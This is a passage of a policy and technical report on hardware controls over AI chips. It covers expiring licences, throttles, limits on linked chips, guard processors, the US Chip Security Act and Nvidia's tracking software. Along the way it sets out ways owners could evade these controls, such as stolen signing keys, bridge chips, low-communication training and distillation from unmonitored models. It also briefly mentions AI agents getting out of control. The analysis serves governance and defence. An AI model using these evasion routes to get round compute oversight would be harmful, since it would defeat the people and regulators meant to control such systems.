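| A thief gets the signing key | The thief can keep any chip running | The thief can slow honest chips or lift a limit |
| The authority loses its only key | Every chip eventually stops for good | Nobody can change the limit again |

The length of a licence determines how long honest owners can keep working through an outage and how long a stolen chip remains usable. Petrie suggests a period of days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. For 10,000 chips, each extra day allows another 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A delay of days is tolerable for stopping a training run that takes three months, but much too slow for stopping an agent that is breaking into a network. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so chips with 30-day licences could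 have run throughout. An off-switch command can take effect in microseconds, but only if somebody decides to send it and it reaches the chip. A chip could use both, with the command for emergencies and an expiring licence in case someone blocks the command.

A stolen signing key would do more damage than any physical attack, because the thief could license every chip that accepts the key without physical access to any of them. Petrie recommends storing keys in dedicated security hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several organisations to sign each licence. If a manufacturer split its chips evenly among ten keys, a thief with one key could unlock only a tenth of them. Requiring several signatures is harder at 23,000 licences a second, because all the signers would need fast automatic systems, which are easier to attack than a key in a vault.

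Both of Petrie's designs are difficult to recover if someone steals the regulator's private key. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can replace the matching public key with an update, but owners who profit from the theft can decline to install it. The security blocks have the public key built into their circuits, so nobody can replace it. The firmware version has a second weak point in the manufacturer's own signing key, because a thief who stole it could produce valid firmware with no licence check. Backup copies protect against losing a key, but each copy must also be guarded against theft.

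An expiring licence also lets anyone who can withhold renewals shut down an honest owner's chips without forging an order. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable if the licensing authority is foreign.

Lawmakers in the United States have so far focused on shutdown commands, and on companies more than chips. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes a bill from July 2026 that would require developers of powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and developers who defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to act quickly enough under such a law to stop an intrusion.

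Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* that a command can be slow because officials have to work out where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that switch. If they lack this information or a narrow enough switch, they have to shut down more than necessary. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

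### What the meter counts

A licence measured in clock cycles has the same problem, because it allows the same number of cycles whether the chip trains a model, answers patients' questions or simulates the weather. The regulator can ask what the chip will be used for before signing the licence, but the chip can't check that it is being used that way.

Other meters would be somewhat more selective. O'Gara and colleagues list several, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy, and data sent over the links between chips. If a licence allowed 10^21 FLOP instead of 30 days of cycles, an H100 used for training would still exhaust it in about a month. An H100 running LLaMA 2-13B for eight long conversations performs only about 10^13 FLOP per second in decode, so the licence would last three to four years. With 100 short conversations at once, it would last about three months.

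Prefill would use up the licence about as fast as training does. A meter on the links between chips would mainly affect large-scale training, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that inference spread over several chips uses those links too. In each case, the owner could also redesign the workload to use less of what the meter counts.

Some proposals would tie permission to the model or workload being run. Tim Fist of CNAS told Knight that a chip might deploy a model only if the model had scored above a threshold on a safety test. Petrie mentions licences for particular model weights or approved workloads as future work for the security blocks.

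*WADJET* (2026) describes a small working prototype that authorises individual jobs. It runs at 125 MHz on a development board, with an accelerator that only multiplies matrices. The processor cannot address the accelerator's controls directly, so software can start a job only through a gate circuit between the two. Each command needs two sealed packets with consecutive sequence numbers, one for the job and one to clear the accelerator's signal afterwards.

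Such a gate gives much finer control than a monthly allowance, but a data-centre GPU would need many approvals. An H100 handling 100 short conversations runs about 2,000 layers of LLaMA 2-13B every second. If each layer counted as a job, one chip would need about 2,000 approvals a second. Larger jobs would require fewer approvals, but each approval would reveal less about what the chip was doing. The seal proves only that someone approved the job, so the approver still has to know which jobs are dangerous.

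### Slowing down instead of stopping

An expired licence does not have to stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest reduced capacity as an alternative, and Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an expired GPU falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The choice of speed determines both how much an honest owner suffers from a late licence and how much a dishonest one can still do. If the limit slowed all work equally, the effects would be:

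| Speed after expiry | One decode step for 8 conversations with LLaMA 2-13B on an H100 | Time for 32,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 24 milliseconds | 90 days |
| One fifth | 119 milliseconds | 15 months |
| One eighth | 190 milliseconds | 2 years |
| One hundredth | 2.4 seconds | 25 years |
| Zero | No output | Never |

At a fifth of normal speed, a chatbot would write a 1,000-token answer in about two minutes, which is slow but usable. At a hundredth, the answer would take 40 minutes, but the owner could still save work in progress, which is valuable in a large training run. However, 32,000 expired chips running at that speed would together do the work of 320 licensed ones. That is enough for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans new training.

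The fallback could also slow some workloads more than others, without the chip having to identify what it was running. If a chip closed most of its L2 cache, as Ma and Forzani's way limiter does, when its licence expired, it would still generate answers at almost normal speed. Training would probably become several times slower, though Ma and Forzani did not test training. A regulator could start with that limit and move to 1 per cent if the owner still had no licence a week later, so a brief outage would do little harm to most chatbots.

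## Limits on linked chips and programmable guard processors

A licence acts on one chip at a time, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A limit on those exchanges could slow the largest training runs while leaving each chip at full speed. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed such a limit in 2024, called a "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues describe a fixed set as a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The H800, by contrast, had slower links to every other chip.

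Ansari traces one suggested limit on bandwidth outside the group, less than 1 GB per second, to a BIS request for comment. An H100's links inside a server carry 900 GB per second. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets of chips among the mechanisms that the United States could require in exported chips.

### How a chip would recognise its group

The manufacturer of a fixed set would authorise each chip to exchange data only with the other chips in the set. Protected circuits would check the connections, and each chip would disable itself if it detected altered firmware or an extra chip. This complicates repairs, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the set has to accept genuine replacements without letting the owner increase the number of chips.

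O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A chip may link to others only up to a maximum number, which only a regulator or another trusted body can change. An operator with permission for a larger project could get a higher cap without buying new chips.

It is unclear which part of a cluster should enforce either limit. Management software can show the whole cluster, but the owner may be able to alter that software. Chips and network switches are harder to alter, but receive information only about adjacent devices. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that chips encrypt everything they send to each other. Only chips with the right keys could read the data, so whoever issues the keys could limit the size of the group. The H100 already has encryption circuits for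 its PCIe connection, but the faster NVLink ports would need them too. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, since encryption also stops thieves from copying a model as it passes between chips.

Limiting groups rather than individual chips may let an attacker get around the limits by altering one chip in each group and using those chips as bridges to carry the combined gradients between groups. Dividing 32,000 H100s into groups of 72 gives about 444 groups. If altering a chip takes an hour, as assumed earlier, altering one per group would take less than three weeks, compared with more than three and a half years for all 32,000.

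### The effect on training and inference

Suppose several groups train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each group has its own copy. After every training step, each group sends an update for every parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, that is 140 GB:

140 GB ÷ 900 GB/s ≈ 0.16 seconds

140 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 140 seconds

If the arithmetic for one step takes ten seconds, the slow links lengthen the step from about 10.2 seconds to 150, so training takes almost 15 times as long. A real exchange could take about twice as long as this estimate assumes, because the groups also have to distribute the combined result.

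The effect of the limit depends on whether the rule applies it to the group as a whole or to each chip. If it applies to the group, the update takes 140 seconds. If each chip has its own allowance of 1 GB per second, a group of 64 chips can divide the update into 64 parts and send it in 2.2 seconds, so training takes only about a fifth longer.

Most inference needs far less outside traffic. A prompt of 8,192 tokens is about 33 kB of text, which takes 33 microseconds to send at 1 GB per second. The model's internal traffic stays inside the group if the group is large enough to hold the model.

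Some inference would still slow down. Operators who run prefill and decode on separate servers have to move the KV cache from one to the other. For LLaMA 2-13B and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the cache is 6.7 GB, so moving it between groups would take 6.7 seconds instead of about 7 milliseconds. To avoid this delay, these operators would have to keep both phases inside one group. Scientific simulations that run on thousands of linked chips would probably slow down too, and that would be harder to avoid.

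### Training that seldom communicates

Developers can avoid most of the slowdown by exchanging updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, each group trains its own copy of the model for 100 to 500 steps, then sends only the difference between its new and starting parameters. The groups average these differences, apply the result and continue.

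For the model with 70 billion parameters and ten-second steps, the cost of waiting falls quickly:

| Steps between exchanges | Extra time at 1 GB/s | Extra time at 0.125 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400% | 11,200% |
| 10 | 140% | 1,120% |
| 100 | 14% | 112% |
| 500 | 2.8% | 22% |

With 500 steps between exchanges, each group trains for 5,000 seconds and then waits 140 seconds. The last column uses a stricter proposed cap of 0.125 GB per second for a whole rack of 72 chips. This cap comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, a company developing ways to verify limits on AI training.

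Even that cap may be too high. Newer versions of DiLoCo send the differences as 4-bit numbers, which would reduce the extra time in the bottom right cell from 22 to 5.6 per cent. To double the training time in that case, a regulator would have to set the cap at 7 MB per second. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully loaded rack needs 5 to 6 MB per second to serve text, and 30 to 60 MB per second for requests with many images. A cap strict enough to hinder this kind of training would therefore also slow some ordinary inference.

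Developers have already used the method across continents. Ansari, writing in April 2026, cites runs of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and Lucid Computing gives about the same size for the largest public DiLoCo-type runs. One of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged 8-bit updates every 38 minutes. For 10 billion parameters, that is 10 GB per exchange, or an average of 4.4 MB per second, far below either cap. Developers may well have trained larger models this way since INTELLECT-1, which dates from 2024.

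INTELLECT-1 seems to have lost little hardware efficiency. Its chips reached 36 to 41 per cent of their peak speed, compared with 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in the usual way. But these figures don't measure how much the model learned. Copies that train separately for hundreds of steps drift apart, and averaging them can waste some of the work. Ansari quotes an assessment that it is still unclear how far such training can keep up with the frontier.

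The fixed set would be effective against this method only if infrequent exchange required an enormous amount of extra training. If the developer had to do 20 per cent more training, the run with 70 billion parameters would take about 1.23 times as long as an unrestricted one. It would take almost 15 times as long if the developer exchanged updates after every step.

### Groups too small to hold the model

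A regulator could exploit DiLoCo's requirement that each group of chips hold a complete copy of the model, together with the extra data that training needs. Lucid Computing puts the memory needed at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, which is 560 to 1,120 GB for 70 billion parameters. That takes 7 to 14 H100s, before counting intermediate results. Serving the same model at 16 bits per parameter takes 140 GB, which fits on two H100s. A group of four could therefore answer users' questions but could not hold a copy for training.

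Lucid Computing applies this idea to the largest models. In its example, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory can serve a model of 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. Training a model ten times larger would need 480 to 960 TB, so one copy would take up 36 to 71 racks. The racks would have to exchange data for every token, because each would hold only some of the layers and pass its results to the next.

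With 36 racks, each token crosses 35 boundaries on the way forward and 35 on the way back, and about 32 kB crosses each time. A rack could process 12,000 tokens per second without the cap. With a cap of 125 million bytes per second, training slows by a factor of:

12,000 × 70 × 32,768 ÷ 125,000,000 ≈ 220

Developers could reduce this by compressing the data and using slower memory to fit the model into 16 racks. Lucid Computing would therefore add a router that sends each request to a random rack. Developers could not reliably send one rack's results to the rack that needs them, and most of the capped traffic would go to the wrong racks. Lucid Computing concludes that training would take at least 350 times as long, or need 350 times as many chips.

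That figure depends heavily on the cap and on which racks share a router. A cap of 1 GB per second for the whole rack would reduce the factor to about 45, and the same cap on each of the 72 chips would remove it. If the owner could choose which racks share a router, the factor could fall to about 25, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to reassign the racks at random. The company has not built or tested the system, and an AI model produced the numerical analysis.

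The design also makes some inference less convenient. An agent could not search the web or run code inside the rack, so it would have to send each request to a separate system. The result would return to a random rack, which would have to reread the whole conversation. An 8,192-token prefill with LLaMA 2-13B takes 0.22 seconds on an H100. At that rate, an agent that used tools 100 times would spend an extra 22 seconds on rereading.

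A more serious problem is that a group big enough to serve a frontier model can train a smaller one alone. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 5.4 to 10.7 TB of memory for training, which would fit in the rack. Its main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the useful speed Lucid Computing assumes, 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second, one rack could repeat the run in about 133 days without sending data outside. Lucid Computing says its estimates do not cover models that fit in one rack, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning there. Limits on links can therefore slow the training of models larger than those already in service, but they can't enforce a low compute ceiling.

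### A guard processor beside the accelerator

A processor that monitors the computation itself could enforce more detailed rules than a limit on links. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which would put each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a small guard processor, called a "guarantee processor". The guard processor would sit between the accelerator and everything outside, read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and have access to part of the accelerator's internal state.

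The parties could use the guard processor only to prove claims, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train. The processor would sign the claim without revealing the model or its data. The parties could also have it enforce rules by blocking work that broke them. It would have to be open source so that rival states could check its design for hidden controls.

The enclosure protects both chips. If its sensors detect an intrusion, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that IBM and another company, Private Machines, already sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest American certification. Nobody has publicly broken these models, although someone did break an older IBM model. An accelerator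 is harder to enclose because it gives off much more heat. A cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough for claims about past work, as long as inspectors visit.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the guard functions:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits built into new accelerators | Hardest to separate from the accelerator | Takes years and cannot protect existing chips |
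| A part added to existing servers | Needs less help from the accelerator's designer | Easier to disconnect |
| New firmware for processors already on the chip | Quick to install | Needs the manufacturer's signature and is hard for outsiders to check |
| Software that produces signed records | Quickest to install | Cannot stop the owner from running other software |

Some favour replacing the network interface controller, which connects a server's accelerators to the wider network, with a guard processor. All traffic between servers passes through this controller, and several manufacturers already sell them to data centres. If all data entering and leaving the accelerator had to pass through the guard processor, an inspector would not need to trust the accelerator's own reports. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator.

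### Enforcing a compute ceiling

A guard processor that enforced a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to count the operations on every accelerator in the run and add them up. It would also have to attach the total to the model. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, restart the chips and continue training with the count reset to zero.

Guard processors could track the total operations used to train a model by recording a hash of its parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. When training starts, the guard processors look up the total attached to that hash. They add the new operations as the run proceeds, and sign the new total together with the hash of the updated model. When the total reaches the ceiling, they block further training unless the accelerators receive a signed approval. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that models leave the enclosure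 only in encrypted form, which other approved devices could decrypt. That would stop a developer from moving a model to unmonitored chips to escape its recorded total.

The log would therefore need at least the chip's identity, the time, the number of operations, and the hashes of the model before and after. If each entry took 200 bytes and each of 32,000 chips made one an hour, a 90-day run would produce about 14 GB. Saving a complete copy of a 70-billion-parameter model every hour, at 140 GB each, would take about 300 TB over the same run. Auditors might still want some copies so they could repeat parts of the training and compare the results.

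Petrie and Aarne list several independent sources for the count: the instructions sent to the accelerator, its memory, its network traffic, its built-in counters and its power draw. An owner who falsified one would have to make the others agree. They would also like the guard processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 cores. It could then check a random sample of the calculations. If the owner falsified 1 per cent of them, 500 random checks would expose at least one false result with a probability of 99.3 per cent:

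1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The operation count attached to a model does not include the compute used to train other models it learned from. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model with far less compute. The smaller model starts with new parameters, so its hash has no link to the teacher's. If the developer trained the teacher on unmonitored chips, the guard processors would count only the smaller model's training. To account for the teacher, the log would also have to record where the training data came from, which is much harder to verify than a number of operations.

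### Cost, lead time and readiness

Petrie and Aarne suggest that data centres might accept extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong political support, but they do not estimate what the system would cost. For a data centre with 32,000 accelerators, 2 per cent of the budget pays for 640 of them and 20 per cent for 6,400. An owner might accept the smaller loss in return for better security, but probably not the larger one without a treaty.

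They hoped for deployment by 2027, before companies finish the data centres they are now building. Circuits built into accelerators will miss that date. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop. Adding the four years that Ansari allows for wide deployment brings the total to 5.5 to 8 years.

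Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings that bear on linked chips and guard processors are:

| Ansari's rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Inspecting data centres; refusing cloud customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Limiting cluster size with outside network equipment |
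| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP securely on the chip; flexHEG claims; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Link limits built into the chip; training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

The rating for a limit on links depends on whether the limit is built into the chip or into the network around it. A government that wanted a limit soon would have to put ordinary network equipment around each rack and send inspectors to look for hidden cables and wireless transmitters. This approach, which Lucid Computing's design takes, is less secure than circuits inside the chip, but it also works with chips that data centres already own.

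Despite the rating, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, though early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules. A partial version could use existing encryption features, a modified network controller, seals and cameras. One of its gaps in April 2025 was that Nvidia's protected mode, which keeps a workload's data private and can prove what software is running, did not yet work across several servers. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators, so proof from one server would cover only a small part of it.

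### Who controls the updates

Updatable rules would avoid some problems of fixed limits, which cannot be adjusted when policy or algorithms change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal, made it a basic requirement that decision-makers could change the rules without replacing hardware. A new rule could lower the FLOP ceiling, reduce the size of a group of linked chips or require a safety test during training.

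Updates could also repair security flaws that owners would rather keep, as miners kept Nvidia's faulty driver. To make owners install these repairs, CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is current. Petrie and colleagues suggest a deadline of about three months, which the authority could shorten in an emergency.

One objection is that whoever controls the updates also controls what the chips can do. An authority that can change the ceiling to 10^24 FLOP can also set it to zero or exempt its own companies. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to sign each rule, so that no state could impose one alone.

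Requiring several signatures shares out this power, but it also lets key holders block updates. If n states hold keys and an update needs k signatures, any k states can impose a rule and any n − k + 1 can prevent one. With five states and four required signatures, any two states can block every update. With a three-month deadline, they could also stop all the chips by refusing to sign the next routine version. Requiring only three signatures would make this harder, but three states could then impose rules on the other two.

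Petrie and Aarne's design could reduce this risk because it allows different kinds of update to require different approvals. For example, repairs could need fewer signatures than new rules, and states could check the open-source code for restrictions hidden in a repair. But an update may also change who has to approve later updates, so a temporary majority could make its control permanent. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible basic rule, which would protect some uses from later majorities.

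States that make advanced chips could also escape the limits by resuming production of chips without guard processors, an option that states importing all their chips would not have.

In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, the major powers would stay in such an agreement if leaving gave a state at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If staying is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, leaving at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as staying. A state that saw a smaller risk of catastrophe, or expected more from winning, would therefore have a reason to leave.

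The guard processor could also verify claims without being able to restrict the accelerator. No state could then use it to shut down another's chips, but a forbidden training run would continue at full speed, and other governments would have to find their own way to stop it.

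## The dispute over mandatory controls in Nvidia's chips

Since 2025, Nvidia and members of the US Congress have argued over whether chips sold abroad should carry controls that their buyers did not ask for. The bill at the centre of the argument, the Chip Security Act, aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. It deals mainly with locating chips, but a throttle would raise the same questions of who may interfere with a chip that someone else owns and how the owner can find out what is inside it.

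### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House a week later. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" in every covered chip before export. It would cover the advanced chips that export rules already restrict, and computers containing them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

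Unlike the first stage, the second stage left room for mechanisms that slow or disable a chip. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The bill did not define "modify the functionality", which is broad enough to cover a throttle or a complete shutdown. The study would have to estimate each mechanism's effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities it would create and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. Commerce would then have to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within another two years, so it could have imposed a throttle about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress. The bill applied only to chips going abroad, so it would not have put a throttle in any American data centre.

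Later versions were looser. That summer, the House Rules Committee (2025) published an amendment that gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. Another draft from the committee counted regular inspections at the buyer's site as a security mechanism, along with certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). It does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and the Commerce Department could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness (ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) disclaims any legal expertise but makes the sound objection that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections,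 so buyers might know when to expect them, a problem that nuclear inspectors address with surprise visits.

By November 2026, the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The version the House had passed contained nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so some exporters might be able to comply by keeping count of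 their chips without changing them.

### The case for tracking

The bill's supporters argue that export limits achieve little if buyers can pass the chips on. A House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored a separate bill to reward whistleblowers, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

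At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Smuggling on the alleged scale could therefore undermine a limit on large training runs. But the public evidence of smuggling is uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified $13.4 million worth of certain Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes. The group also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. A purchase does not prove that the hardware reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Location checks would help settle such cases.

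The dispute also covers whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has a stake in the claim and nothing in writing to support it, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Still, the company has since built much of what he describes.

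Timing a chip's replies can show that it is outside China, at least in some places. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland or even on Hainan, China's southern island, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to rule out China. Real networks are slower than light, and a chip in a permitted location could fail the test if its connection is poor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that such checks would be unreliable and ineffective on a large scale.

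A smuggled chip could also stop replying to the check. That would give investigators a lead, but the chip would still run at full speed. To restrict a chip that doesn't reply, Commerce would have to combine the check with a control on the chip itself, such as a licence that expires.

### Nvidia's answer to two governments

In China, Nvidia faced the opposite suspicion, that its chips contained a backdoor. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, the slowed chip it had designed for Chinese buyers. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

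Nvidia replied in August with a blog post in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these features and urged American policymakers not to require them. Reber argued that good security uses several layers so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system, whereas a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that exposes every chip to attackers. He called it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

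His precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government hold a spare key. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw that let users keep the strong encryption while making the government's key useless. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law wrongly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders in through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will escape a control than that criminals will seize it. It also supports Nvidia's warning about trust, since hardly anyone wanted the chip and only one commercial phone ever used it.

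Reber's argument applies only partly to a throttle. Much of the post is about secret controls, and a government could require a throttle openly. Nvidia's firmware-signing keys are already a shared point of failure. But owners normally decide when to install firmware, while an order to slow down would take effect without their consent. A throttle would therefore let someone with a stolen key affect more chips, more quickly.

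Reber accepts optional software "controlled by the user", such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. By that standard, a company could reasonably want a throttle on its own chips in case one of its AI agents got out of control, as long as the company held the key. The parking-brake objection is strongest when the owner is the suspect, as in a smuggling case, because the control is then useful only if the owner can't switch it off.

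### Software that reports but cannot slow

Nvidia's own solution was software. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional program that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced a monitoring service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that it "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations".

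The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. A program on each server sends readings such as power draw, temperature and memory bandwidth to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see them. The service also checks whether someone has altered the chip. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings with a certificate based on Nvidia's root of trust, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand, but only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100s and H200s can only send readings, which is a large gap because the H200 is the most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell to China.

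Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the software was optional, so smugglers could decline to install it. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia later reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, although Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia also promised visits to customers' sites. It said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong that month. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes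 with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for refusing.

Fleet Intelligence could supply part of the detector for a throttling scheme, but it has no limiter. It collects many of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, though Nvidia doesn't describe using them that way. If the software wrongly reports a chip as missing, an official can telephone the owner or visit before anyone loses computing time, whereas an automatic throttle would slow the chip before anyone checked. Reporting does require the owner to reveal where its chips are and how busy they are. It also does nothing about a chip that is in the right country but used by the wrong customer, a problem that Commerce's new rule on remote access is meant to address.

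Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, notes that telemetry cannot shut down a chip but can supply the information needed to decide on a shutdown. A buyer might therefore see compulsory reporting as a step towards compulsory control. Sharma found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

### A forged order to slow down

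Suppose an attacker steals the key that controls a throttle. An order to slow chips does less immediate harm than an order to stop them, but the owner may take longer to notice it. For a data centre with 32,000 chips, the loss might be:

| Forged order | Time before the owner notices and reverses it | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 hour | 32,000 chip-hours |
| Slow to a fifth of normal speed | 1 day | 614,000 chip-hours |
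| Slow by a tenth | 30 days | 2.3 million chip-hours |

The times are assumptions, but the smallest cut could plausibly go unnoticed for weeks. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a cut of a tenth would have lowered the best speed from 43 to about 39 per cent of the chips' peak, which is still within the range it reported. An attacker might not need to slow every chip, because one slow chip can hold up a whole training run.

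Slowing a chip can be as bad as stopping it when the work has deadlines. A program that analyses an image in 20 milliseconds can keep up with a camera that produces 30 a second. At a fifth of its speed, it takes 100 milliseconds per image and misses two out of three. Reber's post mentions self-driving cars and air-traffic radar, where such delays could be dangerous. Many of the other machines on his list, such as casino games, probably don't need chips advanced enough for the bill to cover.

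Owners could detect most forged orders with a regular speed test. One minute of testing a day uses 0.07 per cent of a chip's time. The test would have to include several kinds of work, since a throttle might slow prefill sharply and barely affect decode. Nvidia's chips already report why they have lowered their clock speeds, and a throttle could be added to the reasons they report. An attacker who controlled the host computer could hide that report, but would find it harder to hide the slowdown from an external timer.

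### What an owner can check

Speed tests cannot show that a chip has no hidden throttle. If the throttle responds only to a correctly signed message, the chip behaves normally until that message arrives, and a tester has practically no chance of guessing the signature. The documents that the Chinese regulator demanded could show what Nvidia meant to build, but could not prove that the chips contained nothing else. Nvidia's integrity checks do not help a buyer who distrusts Nvidia, because the company supplies the certificates, the expected values and the server that compares them.

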